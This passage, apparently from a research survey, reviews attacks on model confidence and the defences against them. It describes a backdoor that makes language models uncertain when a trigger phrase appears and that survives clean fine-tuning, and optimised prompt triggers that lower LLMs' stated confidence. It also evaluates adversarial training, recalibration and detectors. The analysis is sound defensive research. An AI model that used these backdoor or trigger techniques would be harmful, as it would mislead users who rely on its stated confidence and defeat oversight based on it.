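A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024; not the team that attacked outliers) built a backdoor that makes a language model uncertain about multiple-choice questions. They retrained four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, half of which contained the trigger.

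The training combines two losses. When the trigger is present, a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence pushes the probabilities of the answer options towards equality. A cross-entropy loss on the model's pre-attack answers keeps the original choice slightly more probable than the others. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

Zeng and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger: an inserted phrase, a small change in wording, and a rewrite in another style. With the inserted phrase, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B, although the test questions came from a different task than the training questions. On medical questions, the rate stayed high for three models but fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B.

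These rates measure how often uncertainty rose, but not by how much. One test counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the entropy by any amount, and another if it enlarged the conformal prediction set. The published rate is the lower of the two. An ineffective trigger would raise entropy about half the time by chance, so 57.2% would be weak evidence that the trigger worked if it came from the entropy test.

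The evidence that answers stayed the same is also indirect. Zeng and colleagues show that accuracy was similar with and without the trigger, but accuracy would also be unchanged if ten right answers became wrong and ten wrong ones became right. Such changes are plausible because the attack leaves the options almost tied. The evidence is much stronger for the image attacks that check every label and for the attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues that checks every character of the reply.

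The backdoor was hard to remove from Mistral-7B. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and a filter that deletes unusual words left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu attacked the numerical confidence that a language model states, using only the model's written replies. One group of attacks edits the question. The attacker removes each word in turn to see which ones most affect the stated confidence, then replaces those words with synonyms or misspellings. Simpler versions make random typos, or randomly replace, swap and remove words. All the edits must keep the question's meaning close to the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

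The other group adds a trigger to the instructions that accompany every question. The attacker starts with many candidate triggers, keeps those that lower confidence most, and combines and mutates them over several generations. One version produces a list of unrelated words and another produces natural-sounding text.

The experiments used 200 general, 200 medical and 200 reasoning questions, and four ways of asking for confidence. This table gives averages over all of them. The first row covers both Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

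| Change | Model | Fall in stated confidence, in points | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced, swapped or removed words | Both | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Random words added | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Word-list trigger | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Natural-sounding trigger | Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Random words added | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 5.9% | 20.6% |
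| Word-list trigger | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| Natural-sounding trigger | GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 25.9% |

Most of these attacks do not preserve the label. They often change the answer, and sometimes they affect it far more than the confidence. The published percentages imply that when Llama-3-8B gave a plain answer to the general questions, random typos changed 158 of 200 answers but lowered the stated confidence on only 51. So in at least 107 cases, the model changed its answer and its stated confidence did not fall.

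The natural-sounding trigger on GPT-3.5 came closest to preserving answers. It changed only slightly more answers than random words did, but lowered confidence by about six points more. In its strongest result, confidence fell by 16.7 points while only 5.1% of the correct answers changed. Obadinma and Zhu also tested variants that focus on confidence. They found that vulnerability was not strongly tied to whether the answer changed, but that the largest shifts in confidence came with changed answers.

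Their headline figures of a 30-point fall in confidence and changes to 100% of right answers should be read with caution. The largest average fall, 29.5 points, came when Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering. The trigger changed every right answer in that setting, but the percentages imply that only 11 of the 200 were right. Another 100% result, for random typos, rests on just seven right answers. These scores are so low that the scoring software may have misread the format of the model's answers.

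Attacks meant only to make a model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence reduced its accuracy but lowered its stated confidence by 5% at most. Stated confidence is therefore a poor way to detect ordinary attacks. When the prompt directly asked for a low score, GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell much further, by 48.7 points in the setting where it reasoned first, and only 7.3% of its right answers changed. Anyone who can edit a system's instructions can do this without an optimised trigger, though a person reading the instructions would notice the request.

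Paraphrasing the prompt did not reliably protect Llama-3-8B. In one test, paraphrasing an ordinary prompt lowered confidence by 0.5 points, while paraphrasing a prompt with a natural-sounding trigger left confidence 34.5 points below its original level. Filters that look for suspicious text missed most of the harmful prompts.

Larger models were not clearly safer. In a smaller set of tests, edits to the questions lowered stated confidence by 4 to 7 points on average for both Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All the language models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

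## Adversarial training as a defence: theory against experiment

Unlike paraphrasing and text filters, which did little to protect language models, adversarial training changes the model itself. It is the standard defence against attacks that change an image classifier's label, but studies disagree about whether it also protects the classifier's confidence.

During training, the developer perturbs each image to raise the loss, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

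$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f^{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an ordinary attack, usually PGD, and it pays no attention to whether the label survives.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained network and found no significant gain in robustness to ACE. Emde and colleagues found that adversarial training partly protected calibration. In the study that introduced the uncertainty span, Ledda and colleagues argue that existing adversarially trained models protect uncertainty well enough to make a special defence unnecessary.

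### The argument from entropy

Ledda and colleagues consider two classes, A and B, and so much training data that only aleatoric uncertainty remains. At some input, a share $z$ of the examples belongs to class A, and the network gives A the probability $\alpha$. Its average loss there is

$$-z\log\alpha - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha)$$

This is lowest at $\alpha = z$, so ordinary training leads to a calibrated network.

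Now suppose an attacker can move the output by $\beta$, always against the true label. For an example of class A, the probability of A falls to $\alpha-\beta$. For an example of class B, the probability of B falls to $1-\alpha-\beta$. The loss becomes

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

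The same result in another form is

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\big(z-\tfrac12\big)$$

Adversarial training therefore shrinks every output's distance from one half by the same proportion. If $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network outputs 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 in natural-log units. This gives the theorem that an adversarially trained classifier never has lower entropy on an unaltered input than an ordinarily trained one.

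The published theorem is stated for any $\beta \ge 0$, but the derivation works only for $\beta$ below one half, because above that no output keeps both logarithms finite.

### From higher entropy to a narrower span

The theorem applies to unaltered inputs, whereas the uncertainty span depends on what an attack can do. Ledda and colleagues connect the two with one argument for each end of the span. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network whose labels are hard to flip is also hard to push to maximum entropy. At the low end, the network's entropy starts higher, so an attacker must reduce it further to reach any given low value.

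The second argument is incomplete, because higher entropy can also make a prediction easier to move. Take an input with $z = 0.99$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives an output of 0.79 after adversarial training. Suppose the attacker can then shift the two-class score by 1 in either direction:

| Training | Output before the attack | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
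| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The same shift gives the adversarially trained network a span almost four times as wide, because entropy changes little with the score when the output is close to 1. The training would have to cut the attacker's shift to less than a quarter of its size for the spans to match. It may well do this, since it is meant to make the network less sensitive to perturbations, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

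The theorem also depends heavily on $\beta$ being the same at every output. In the linear classifier, an attacker with a given budget shifts the score by a fixed amount, which changes the probability less near 0 or 1. If that shift is 1 and $z = 0.9$, minimising the loss under attack gives an output of about 0.96. The network is then overconfident, because a large score provides a margin against the attack. In practice, larger scores tend to need larger weights, which also increase the attacker's shift. If the shift is always half the score, the best output is about 0.84, and the network is underconfident again. So whether adversarial training raises or lowers confidence depends on how the attacker's effect varies with the output.

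With more than two classes, the argument about the upper end weakens too. Suppose a ten-class network gives its predicted class 0.4 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The predicted class leads each of the others by 0.33, yet the entropy is 1.99 out of a maximum of 2.30. A tie between two classes, with nothing for the others, has an entropy of only 0.69. An attacker can raise entropy far without coming close to changing the predicted class.

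Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. They offer it as a guide for research rather than a final theory. Its main prediction, that adversarially trained networks are underconfident, holds for nearly all the models they tested.

### Twenty-three public models

Ledda and colleagues took 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained classifiers. They attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset with 150 PGD steps, using a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. To lower entropy they used the stabilising attack, and to raise it they pushed the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Their main measure is the mean uncertainty span:

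$$\mathrm{MUS} = \mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - H\big(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta^{\uparrow}$ and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ are the perturbations that raise and lower entropy. Neither attack had to preserve the label, so the spans may be wider than a label-preserving attacker could achieve.

The table lists some of the models under the study's own labels, with C for CIFAR-10 and I for ImageNet. A positive signed ECE means the model is underconfident.

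| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Mean span | Signed ECE, no attack | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| C13 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| C11 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| C4 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| C1 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
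| C14 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| I8 | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| I4 | 55.6% | 26.2% | 2.033 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| I1 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The maximum entropy is 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet. The mean spans are therefore 15% to 40% of this maximum on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet.

These figures exclude C10, which had the narrowest span, at 0.149. Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable. C10 has an architecture that solves a differential equation, and such networks are known to give gradient-based attacks misleading gradients, so the attack may have failed to find the damaging perturbations.

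Entropy also varied considerably between images, which the averages don't show. Under the underconfidence attack, the entropies for C1, C3, C4 and C8 split into two groups, with some staying near 0.1 and others jumping to around 1.6. C2's entropies varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.120 across images, compared with 0.579 for C1.

The main ranking includes no ordinarily trained network, so it can show which adversarially trained models are steadier, but not how much the training helped. The one direct comparison is on a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture. With a budget of 8/255, the mean span was 0.25 for an adversarially trained model and 2.64 for an ordinary one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The difference is large, but the two models also have different architectures, and the ordinary one is an older design.

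In the segmentation test, an attack meant to lower uncertainty by giving every pixel the same label also raised it in some places. Where the attack failed to flip the labels, it left the pixels closer to a decision boundary, which made their predictions more uncertain. Ledda and colleagues had to combine it with the stabilising attack to reduce uncertainty reliably.

### A narrow span can mean a flat output

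The mean span is an imperfect measure of robustness because it depends on how spread out a model's confidences are. Suppose a two-class network gives a prediction a confidence of 0.9, and an attacker can shift its score by 1 in either direction. The span is 0.38. If the developer divides every score by ten, the span drops to 0.01, but the attacker can still reorder the same pairs of predictions because dividing all scores by a constant doesn't change their ranking.

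Ledda and colleagues report a slight link between robust labels and a narrow span. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.44, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. A narrow span correlates more strongly with underconfidence before any attack, at about 0.84. On ImageNet, with only eight models, the two correlations are similar, at 0.55 and 0.58.

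C2 is the clearest case. It has the narrowest reliable span, although its labels are the third easiest to flip among the 15 CIFAR-10 models. It is right on 86% of images, but its signed ECE implies a mean confidence of about 0.47. Even without an attack, a system that refers predictions with confidence below 0.9 to a person would refer most of C2's correct answers. An operator could recalibrate the model by stretching its scores, but this would widen the span again.

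Underconfidence offsets some of the effect of an overconfidence attack. Nine of the 15 CIFAR-10 models were still underconfident after the attack, which Ledda and colleagues count as natural robustness. But much of this result comes from how underconfident the models were beforehand. I4 was almost perfectly calibrated on average before the attack and badly overconfident after it. Its signed ECE moved by 0.27, three times as far as C13's, although the attack budget for ImageNet was half that for CIFAR-10.

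### Outliers against robust models

The outlier experiments are better evidence that adversarial training helps, because they measure ranking. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 outliers, which were either photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes or MNIST digits. They attacked only the outliers, to make them look familiar. The table gives the AUROC for using entropy to tell outliers from familiar images.

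| Model | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Digits, no attack | Digits, 4/255 | Digits, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.830 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.745 |
| C5 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.635 | 0.599 |
| C6 | 0.836 | 0.767 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.621 | 0.589 |
| C9 | 0.818 | 0.741 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| C13 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
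| C14 | 0.840 | 0.587 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

Five of the six models still ranked the CIFAR-100 outliers better than chance with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In Stoica and colleagues' experiments, an overconfidence attack with the same budget reduced a ResNet-18's AUROC to 0.038. The two studies used different outliers and scores, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

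C14, the exception, was the best of the six at detecting CIFAR-100 outliers before the attack and by far the worst afterwards, when its AUROC fell to 0.348 and it scored most outliers as more familiar than the real CIFAR-10 images. It also has the widest mean span of the CIFAR-10 models. The same attack on digits hardly affected it, so testing on digits alone would have made it look like the most robust of the six.

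The other five models were worse at detecting digits than at detecting photographs of new classes, even without an attack, although digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. C13's AUROC on digits was 0.602, not far above chance. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, while an image far from the training data is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Flat outputs may also contribute, since a network that is already uncertain about ordinary photographs has less room to show greater uncertainty about strange images. Attacks do little further damage on digits partly because detection was already poor.

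### Calibration with and without the defence

Emde and colleagues ran the same four label-preserving attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of their networks and measured the calibration error. This is the most direct comparison available for image classifiers.

| Attack | ImageNet 2/255, ordinary | ImageNet 2/255, adversarial | CIFAR-10 8/255, ordinary | CIFAR-10 8/255, adversarial |
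|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% | 3.06% | 20.69% |
| Raise loss, true label | 47.23% | 11.62% | 18.79% | 23.51% |
| Lower loss, true label | 1.06% | 7.36% | 2.49% | 21.84% |
| Underconfidence | 25.17% | 13.54% | 11.87% | 25.59% |
| Overconfidence | 23.72% | 0.91% | 5.19% | 11.92% |

On ImageNet the defence worked by this measure. The underconfidence attack added 21 points to the ordinary network's error and fewer than 5 to the adversarially trained network's. The attack that raises the loss against the true label, a form of maximum miscalibration attack, added 44 points for the ordinary network and fewer than 3 for the adversarially trained one.

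On CIFAR-10, the defended network was worse calibrated than the undefended one under every attack. Its calibration error was 20.69% before any attack, already higher than the undefended network's worst result under attack, so adversarial training raised the error more than any of the attacks did. The attacks added at most 5 percentage points to the defended network's error, compared with up to 16 for the undefended network. This partial resistance is notable because the attacks could use perturbations of up to 8/255, while the training had used perturbations of only up to 3/255.

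The calibration error under the overconfidence attack on ImageNet was only 0.91% because the network started out underconfident, and the attack raised its confidence by about as much as it had been too low. This low error doesn't show that the network's confidences were robust to the attack. With a budget of 3/255 the error rose again, to 3.42%, presumably because the attack had pushed confidence past the point of calibration. If an operator had set a rejection threshold on the unattacked network, far more answers would have passed it under attack, whatever the calibration error.

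### ACE against an adversarially trained network

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ranking instead, comparing a standard EfficientNetB0 with one trained by AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve recognition of ordinary images. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Attack | Ordinary | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| White-box, ε = 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| White-box, ε = 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
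| White-box, ε = 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |

Their conclusion of no significant gain is too strong for the smaller budgets. At a budget of 0.0005 in the white-box setting, AdvProp halved the AURC. A random ranking would score about 223 for the ordinary network and 234 for the AdvProp one, so the ordinary network's confidence had become worse than random, while the AdvProp network's could still help a user choose which answers to check. An ensemble of five ResNet50s had cut AURC by 42% at the same budget, so the two defences gave similar protection.

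At a perturbation size of 0.005, AdvProp no longer protected against the white-box attack. The AdvProp network's AURC was slightly higher than the standard network's, but this reflects its lower accuracy (76.56% against 77.67%), which raises the worst AURC an attacker can cause. The attack raised both networks' AURC to about 99% of its worst possible value. Against the black-box attack, AdvProp still helped at 0.005, with an AURC of 127.3 compared with 185.1 for the standard network, but made little difference at 0.05.

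The AdvProp network's labels did become harder to flip, which may have helped the attacker. ACE halves its step whenever the label changes, so robust labels let it use more of its budget. At the largest white-box budget, the average step it could use was 0.0032 on the AdvProp network and 0.0026 on the ordinary one.

Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training failed because it concentrates on perturbations large enough to cross the decision boundary, leaving the network exposed to smaller ones. They propose training on ACE itself or on a range of smaller budgets. Their results fit this explanation poorly, since AdvProp helped at the small budgets and stopped helping at the largest. It seems more likely that AdvProp made the network only slightly less sensitive, which helped against a tiny perturbation but not against one ten times larger.

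The experiment compares only one pair of networks, which may differ in more than their use of adversarial training. AdvProp is supposed to raise accuracy, but the AdvProp network was less accurate than the ordinary one, so the two were probably not trained with the same recipe.

### Training on confidence attacks

If ordinary adversarial examples are unsuitable for training this defence, a developer can train on confidence attacks instead. Obadinma and colleagues proposed calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT), which does this with images from the maximum miscalibration attack.

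CAAT resembles standard adversarial training, because its attack mostly raises the ordinary training loss, except that the attack has to stop at the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network assigns "dog" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of a dog. An ordinary attack might push that to 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while a label-preserving one can't go below 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. In the entropy argument this amounts to a smaller $\beta$, so CAAT may cause less underconfidence, but it also trains the network less against strong attacks.

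Adversarial calibration training (ACT), from Emde and colleagues, keeps the usual loss for updating the weights but chooses the perturbations by their effect on calibration:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\bar f^{\theta}(x_n+\gamma_n^*),\, y_n\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \gamma^* = \arg\max_{\|\gamma_n\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{calibration}}$$

$\bar f$ is a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over many noisy copies of the input. ACT has two versions. Brier-ACT searches for perturbations that raise the Brier score, which it can do one image at a time. ACCE-ACT searches for perturbations that raise the calibration error, which depends on how the predictions fall into bins, so it must search over a batch of images together. Searching over a batch adds only about 3% to the time an attack takes.

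Emde and colleagues did not train these networks from scratch. They took smoothed classifiers that had already had adversarial training and trained them for ten more epochs, or passes through the data. They then estimated the worst calibration error that any perturbation within a given $\ell_2$ radius could cause. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
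|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 10.90% | 27.83% | 49.30% | 56.36% |
| Ten more epochs of the same | 9.99% | 27.15% | 42.72% | 51.71% |
| Brier-ACT | 9.97% | 27.07% | 41.32% | 52.13% |
| ACCE-ACT | 10.06% | 27.22% | 42.16% | 47.08% |

Most of the improvement came from training for longer. At a radius of 0.50, ten more epochs of ordinary adversarial training gave 6.6 of the 8.0 points that Brier-ACT gained. Only ACCE-ACT at a radius of 1.00 did clearly better than the longer ordinary training, with an error 4.6 points lower. That comparison isn't quite fair, because ACCE-ACT used batches eight times as large and could take up to 20 attack steps, while the others could take at most four. Each figure is also the best among many variants.

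On three other small-image datasets, ACCE-ACT lowered the estimate at a radius of 1.00 by 4 to 11 points compared with the original training. On ImageNet, both versions made a difference of only one or two points.

Emde and colleagues also found that the models with the highest guaranteed accuracy had the best guaranteed calibration at small perturbation radii, but that this relation reversed at large radii. They suggest that guaranteeing a label against large perturbations requires a wide margin over the runner-up class, which can make the network overconfident.

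Training against confidence attacks can also overcorrect. When Kopetzki and colleagues trained a Dirichlet-based model on uncertainty attacks, the model went from accepting nearly every image to rejecting nearly every one.

### Model, budget and measure

Differences in budget can't explain the main disagreement, because Galil and El-Yaniv found less protection despite using smaller budgets. In their white-box attack, AdvProp stopped protecting the ranking at a budget of 0.005. The ResNet50 that Emde and colleagues trained kept its calibration error under 14% at 2/255, or about 0.008, and the ImageNet models in the RobustBench test faced 4/255, or about 0.016. Within individual studies, budget does help explain why AdvProp's white-box gain at 0.0005 disappeared at 0.005, and perhaps also the result for the CIFAR-10 network, which faced attacks well beyond those it was trained on.

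The kind of training is a more plausible explanation. AdvProp aims to improve accuracy on ordinary images, whereas the other two studies used networks trained to withstand attacks. The result from one AdvProp network is therefore weak evidence about networks trained for robustness.

The measures differ just as much, and a network could pass one test and fail the other. A flat network might be right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.52 in its right answers and 0.48 in its wrong ones. An attacker who can move each confidence by only 0.03 can change these to 0.49 and 0.51. This completely reverses a perfect ranking, but with 15 equal bins the calibration error rises only from 38.4% to 40.8%. That 2.4-point rise is close to the 2.6 points that the maximum miscalibration attack added on ImageNet. A small rise in calibration error, like a narrow span, therefore doesn't rule out the damage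 that ACE does.

The outlier tests suggest that networks trained to resist attacks keep some of their uncertainty ranking. But the attacker in those tests moved only the outliers, while ACE moves the confidence of right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Sournac and colleagues found that several training methods that made labels more robust worsened the uncertainty ranking. Running an iterative version of ACE against two networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, would settle whether adversarial training protects the ranking. Both networks would first need to be recalibrated so that a flat output gives neither an advantage.

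On current evidence, the case for adversarial training depends on how a system uses confidence. If the system applies a fixed threshold, adversarial training can greatly reduce how far an attacker shifts the confidence scores, provided the operator first corrects the underconfidence that comes with it. If the system ranks its answers by confidence and checks the least certain, the benefit depends on the attacker's access to the model. In the only direct test, adversarial training gave useful protection at a perturbation budget of just over one colour level against an attacker working from substitute models, but not against one with full access. Against full access, it gave useful protection only at a budget far smaller than one colour level.

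## Other defences: recalibration, detection and guaranteed bounds

Recalibration takes much less computation than adversarial training because it adjusts the network's output without retraining the network. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before applying softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so no label changes. The operator chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images.

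### Why a correction fitted on clean images fails

Obadinma and colleagues ran the query-based maximum miscalibration attack against networks with various defences. With temperature scaling, the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 on clean images and 0.643 under attack. Without temperature scaling, the ECE under attack was slightly lower, at 0.606.

That network was overconfident on clean images, which calls for a $T$ above 1. Suppose an attacker has pushed the confidence of a correct prediction down to 0.55 and that of a wrong one up to 0.993. With two classes and a $T$ of 1.5, scaling lowers these to 0.53 and 0.966. The wrong prediction improves by more than the correct one worsens, but when 88% of predictions are correct, the total error still rises. A $T$ below 1 would help the correct predictions but hurt the wrong ones, and no correction that keeps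 the order of the confidences can undo an attack that has reversed it.

Temperature scaling did reduce the error under attack in the other five combinations of network and dataset, by 2 to 10 points. The largest gain was for the Vision Transformer (ViT) on Caltech-101, which was the most underconfident beforehand. Its fitted $T$ should be below 1, which raises confidence and so counteracts an attack that mostly lowers it.

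Fitting the correction on attacked images hardly helped. Multi-domain temperature scaling uses the network's internal features to choose a separate $T$ for each image. Obadinma and colleagues fitted it on clean images, images with lowered confidence and images with raised confidence. It still ended at 0.617 on the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, partly, they suggest, because it is hard to tell which attack an image has undergone.

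The table gives ECE under attack for these methods and the three discussed next.

| Defence | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 | 0.542 | 0.272 |
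| Splines | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.405 | 0.071 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

Spline recalibration fits a smooth curve that converts confidence into accuracy. Its results range from the worst in the table to nearly the best, and tend to be better for more accurate networks. This is probably because when a network gets 97% of clean images right, even its less confident predictions are mostly right, so the curve assigns them high values. It then does the same for right predictions whose confidence an attacker has lowered. The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 makes more mistakes, so its curve probably converts a confidence of 0.5 into a lower value.

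### Misleading the attacker

AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) slightly alters the logits the system returns so that a query-based search goes in the wrong direction. For example, a patch of noise might lower the network's real confidence from 0.90 to 0.87 while the returned value rises to 0.91. An attacker trying to lower confidence would then discard a patch that worked.

On the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, AAA kept the error under attack to 0.225, but Obadinma and colleagues tested it only against the kind of attack it was designed to mislead. An attacker who computes gradients on the underlying network, or builds the perturbation on a substitute network, doesn't rely on the returned scores to guide the search. Since AAA changes the logits only slightly, the resulting perturbation should still change the reported confidence a lot.

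AAA also worsens calibration on clean images. With AAA, the ViT's ECE on Caltech-101 was 0.189 before any attack and 0.196 after, so most of the error came from the network and the defence rather than the attack.

### Compression scaling

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling specifically for confidence attacks. They assume that a good classifier is usually right and usually confident, so that most of the damage comes from lowered confidence. The method raises low values as follows:

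1. It divides the confidence scale into a few equal bins, usually three or four.
2. It pairs these in order with the same number of narrower bins at the top of the scale, each one fifteenth wide.
3. It moves each prediction to the same relative position in its new bin.
4. It searches for the temperature that gives the input exactly this new confidence.

If $b$ is the old bin and $b'$ the new one, the new confidence is

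$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \min(b') + \frac{\hat{p} - \min(b)}{\mathrm{width}(b)}\,\mathrm{width}(b')$$

With three bins this reduces to $0.8 + 0.2\,\hat{p}$. A confidence of 0.40 becomes 0.88, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.99. After the attack on the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, correct predictions had a mean confidence of about 0.44 and incorrect ones had a mean of at least 0.95. The formula gives an ECE of about 0.22, which agrees with the published 0.218.

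The published ECE of 0.051 for clean images is harder to explain. The formula would raise this network's mean confidence from 0.916 to about 0.98, ten percentage points above its accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so it should be at least about 0.10. The published figure is almost the same as the uncorrected network's 0.052, so it may not include the compression.

Compression hides a classifier's real uncertainty as well as the low confidence caused by an attack. With three bins, no prediction can have a confidence below 0.8, so a system that refers predictions below 0.8 to a person would never refer any. If the classifier were right on only 60% of its inputs, perhaps because conditions had changed, the ECE would be at least 0.2 even without an attack.

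Obadinma and colleagues suggest that an operator can still reject a fixed share of the least confident predictions, because compression largely preserves the ranking by confidence. But a maximum miscalibration attack mostly reverses that ranking, so the operator would reject correct answers and keep wrong ones.

ECE overstates how well compression works, since even a constant confidence of 0.88 would give an ECE near zero on CIFAR-100 under any attack that preserved the predicted labels. A ranking measure such as AURC would reveal this, but Obadinma and colleagues report only calibration measures.

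They also don't describe any attack adapted to a defence. For compression scaling, the attack seems to have worked from the uncompressed scores. It stops when the top two classes are nearly tied, which can't happen while the top class is at 0.8 or more, yet it took a median of 39 queries, about the same as without a defence. Adapting the attack to compression scaling would probably change little, because an attacker can follow compressed scores up and down just as easily, but adapting it to AAA could make a large difference.

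Adversarial training left an error of 0.431 on the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100.

### Detecting attacked inputs

Instead of correcting the confidence, an operator could try to recognise altered images and set them aside. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that look for traces of an attack inside the network:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates, layer by layer, how many directions the data spread out in around an input.
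- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class in the training data, allowing for the spread of each feature.
- SpectralDefense breaks the network's feature maps into spatial frequencies, much as an equaliser separates the pitches in a sound.

Each detector passes its measurements to a logistic regression trained to separate attacked images from others. For LID, the training set contains clean, randomly noisy and attacked images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. An AUROC of 50 is no better than chance. "Ordinary" attacks try to change the predicted label.

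| Detector | Ordinary, query-based | Underconfidence, query-based | Overconfidence, query-based | Ordinary, gradient-based | Underconfidence, gradient-based | Overconfidence, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |

Much of this pattern is probably due to how much of the image each attack alters. The query-based confidence attacks skip the ordinary version's first step, which perturbs the whole image. The gradient-based underconfidence attack drops so much of each update that after ten steps it has changed only about 40% of the pixel values. The overconfidence version changes nearly all of them, and the detectors find it much more easily.

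SpectralDefense's score of 52.3 against the query-based overconfidence attack is weak evidence that the attack is stealthy. The attack used a median of only one query per image, so many of the attacked images were nearly identical to the originals, which left little to detect.

The detectors did better on traffic signs, where all three had an AUROC between 88.8 and 94.8 against the gradient-based underconfidence attack. None scored above 67.8 against the same attack on Caltech-101.

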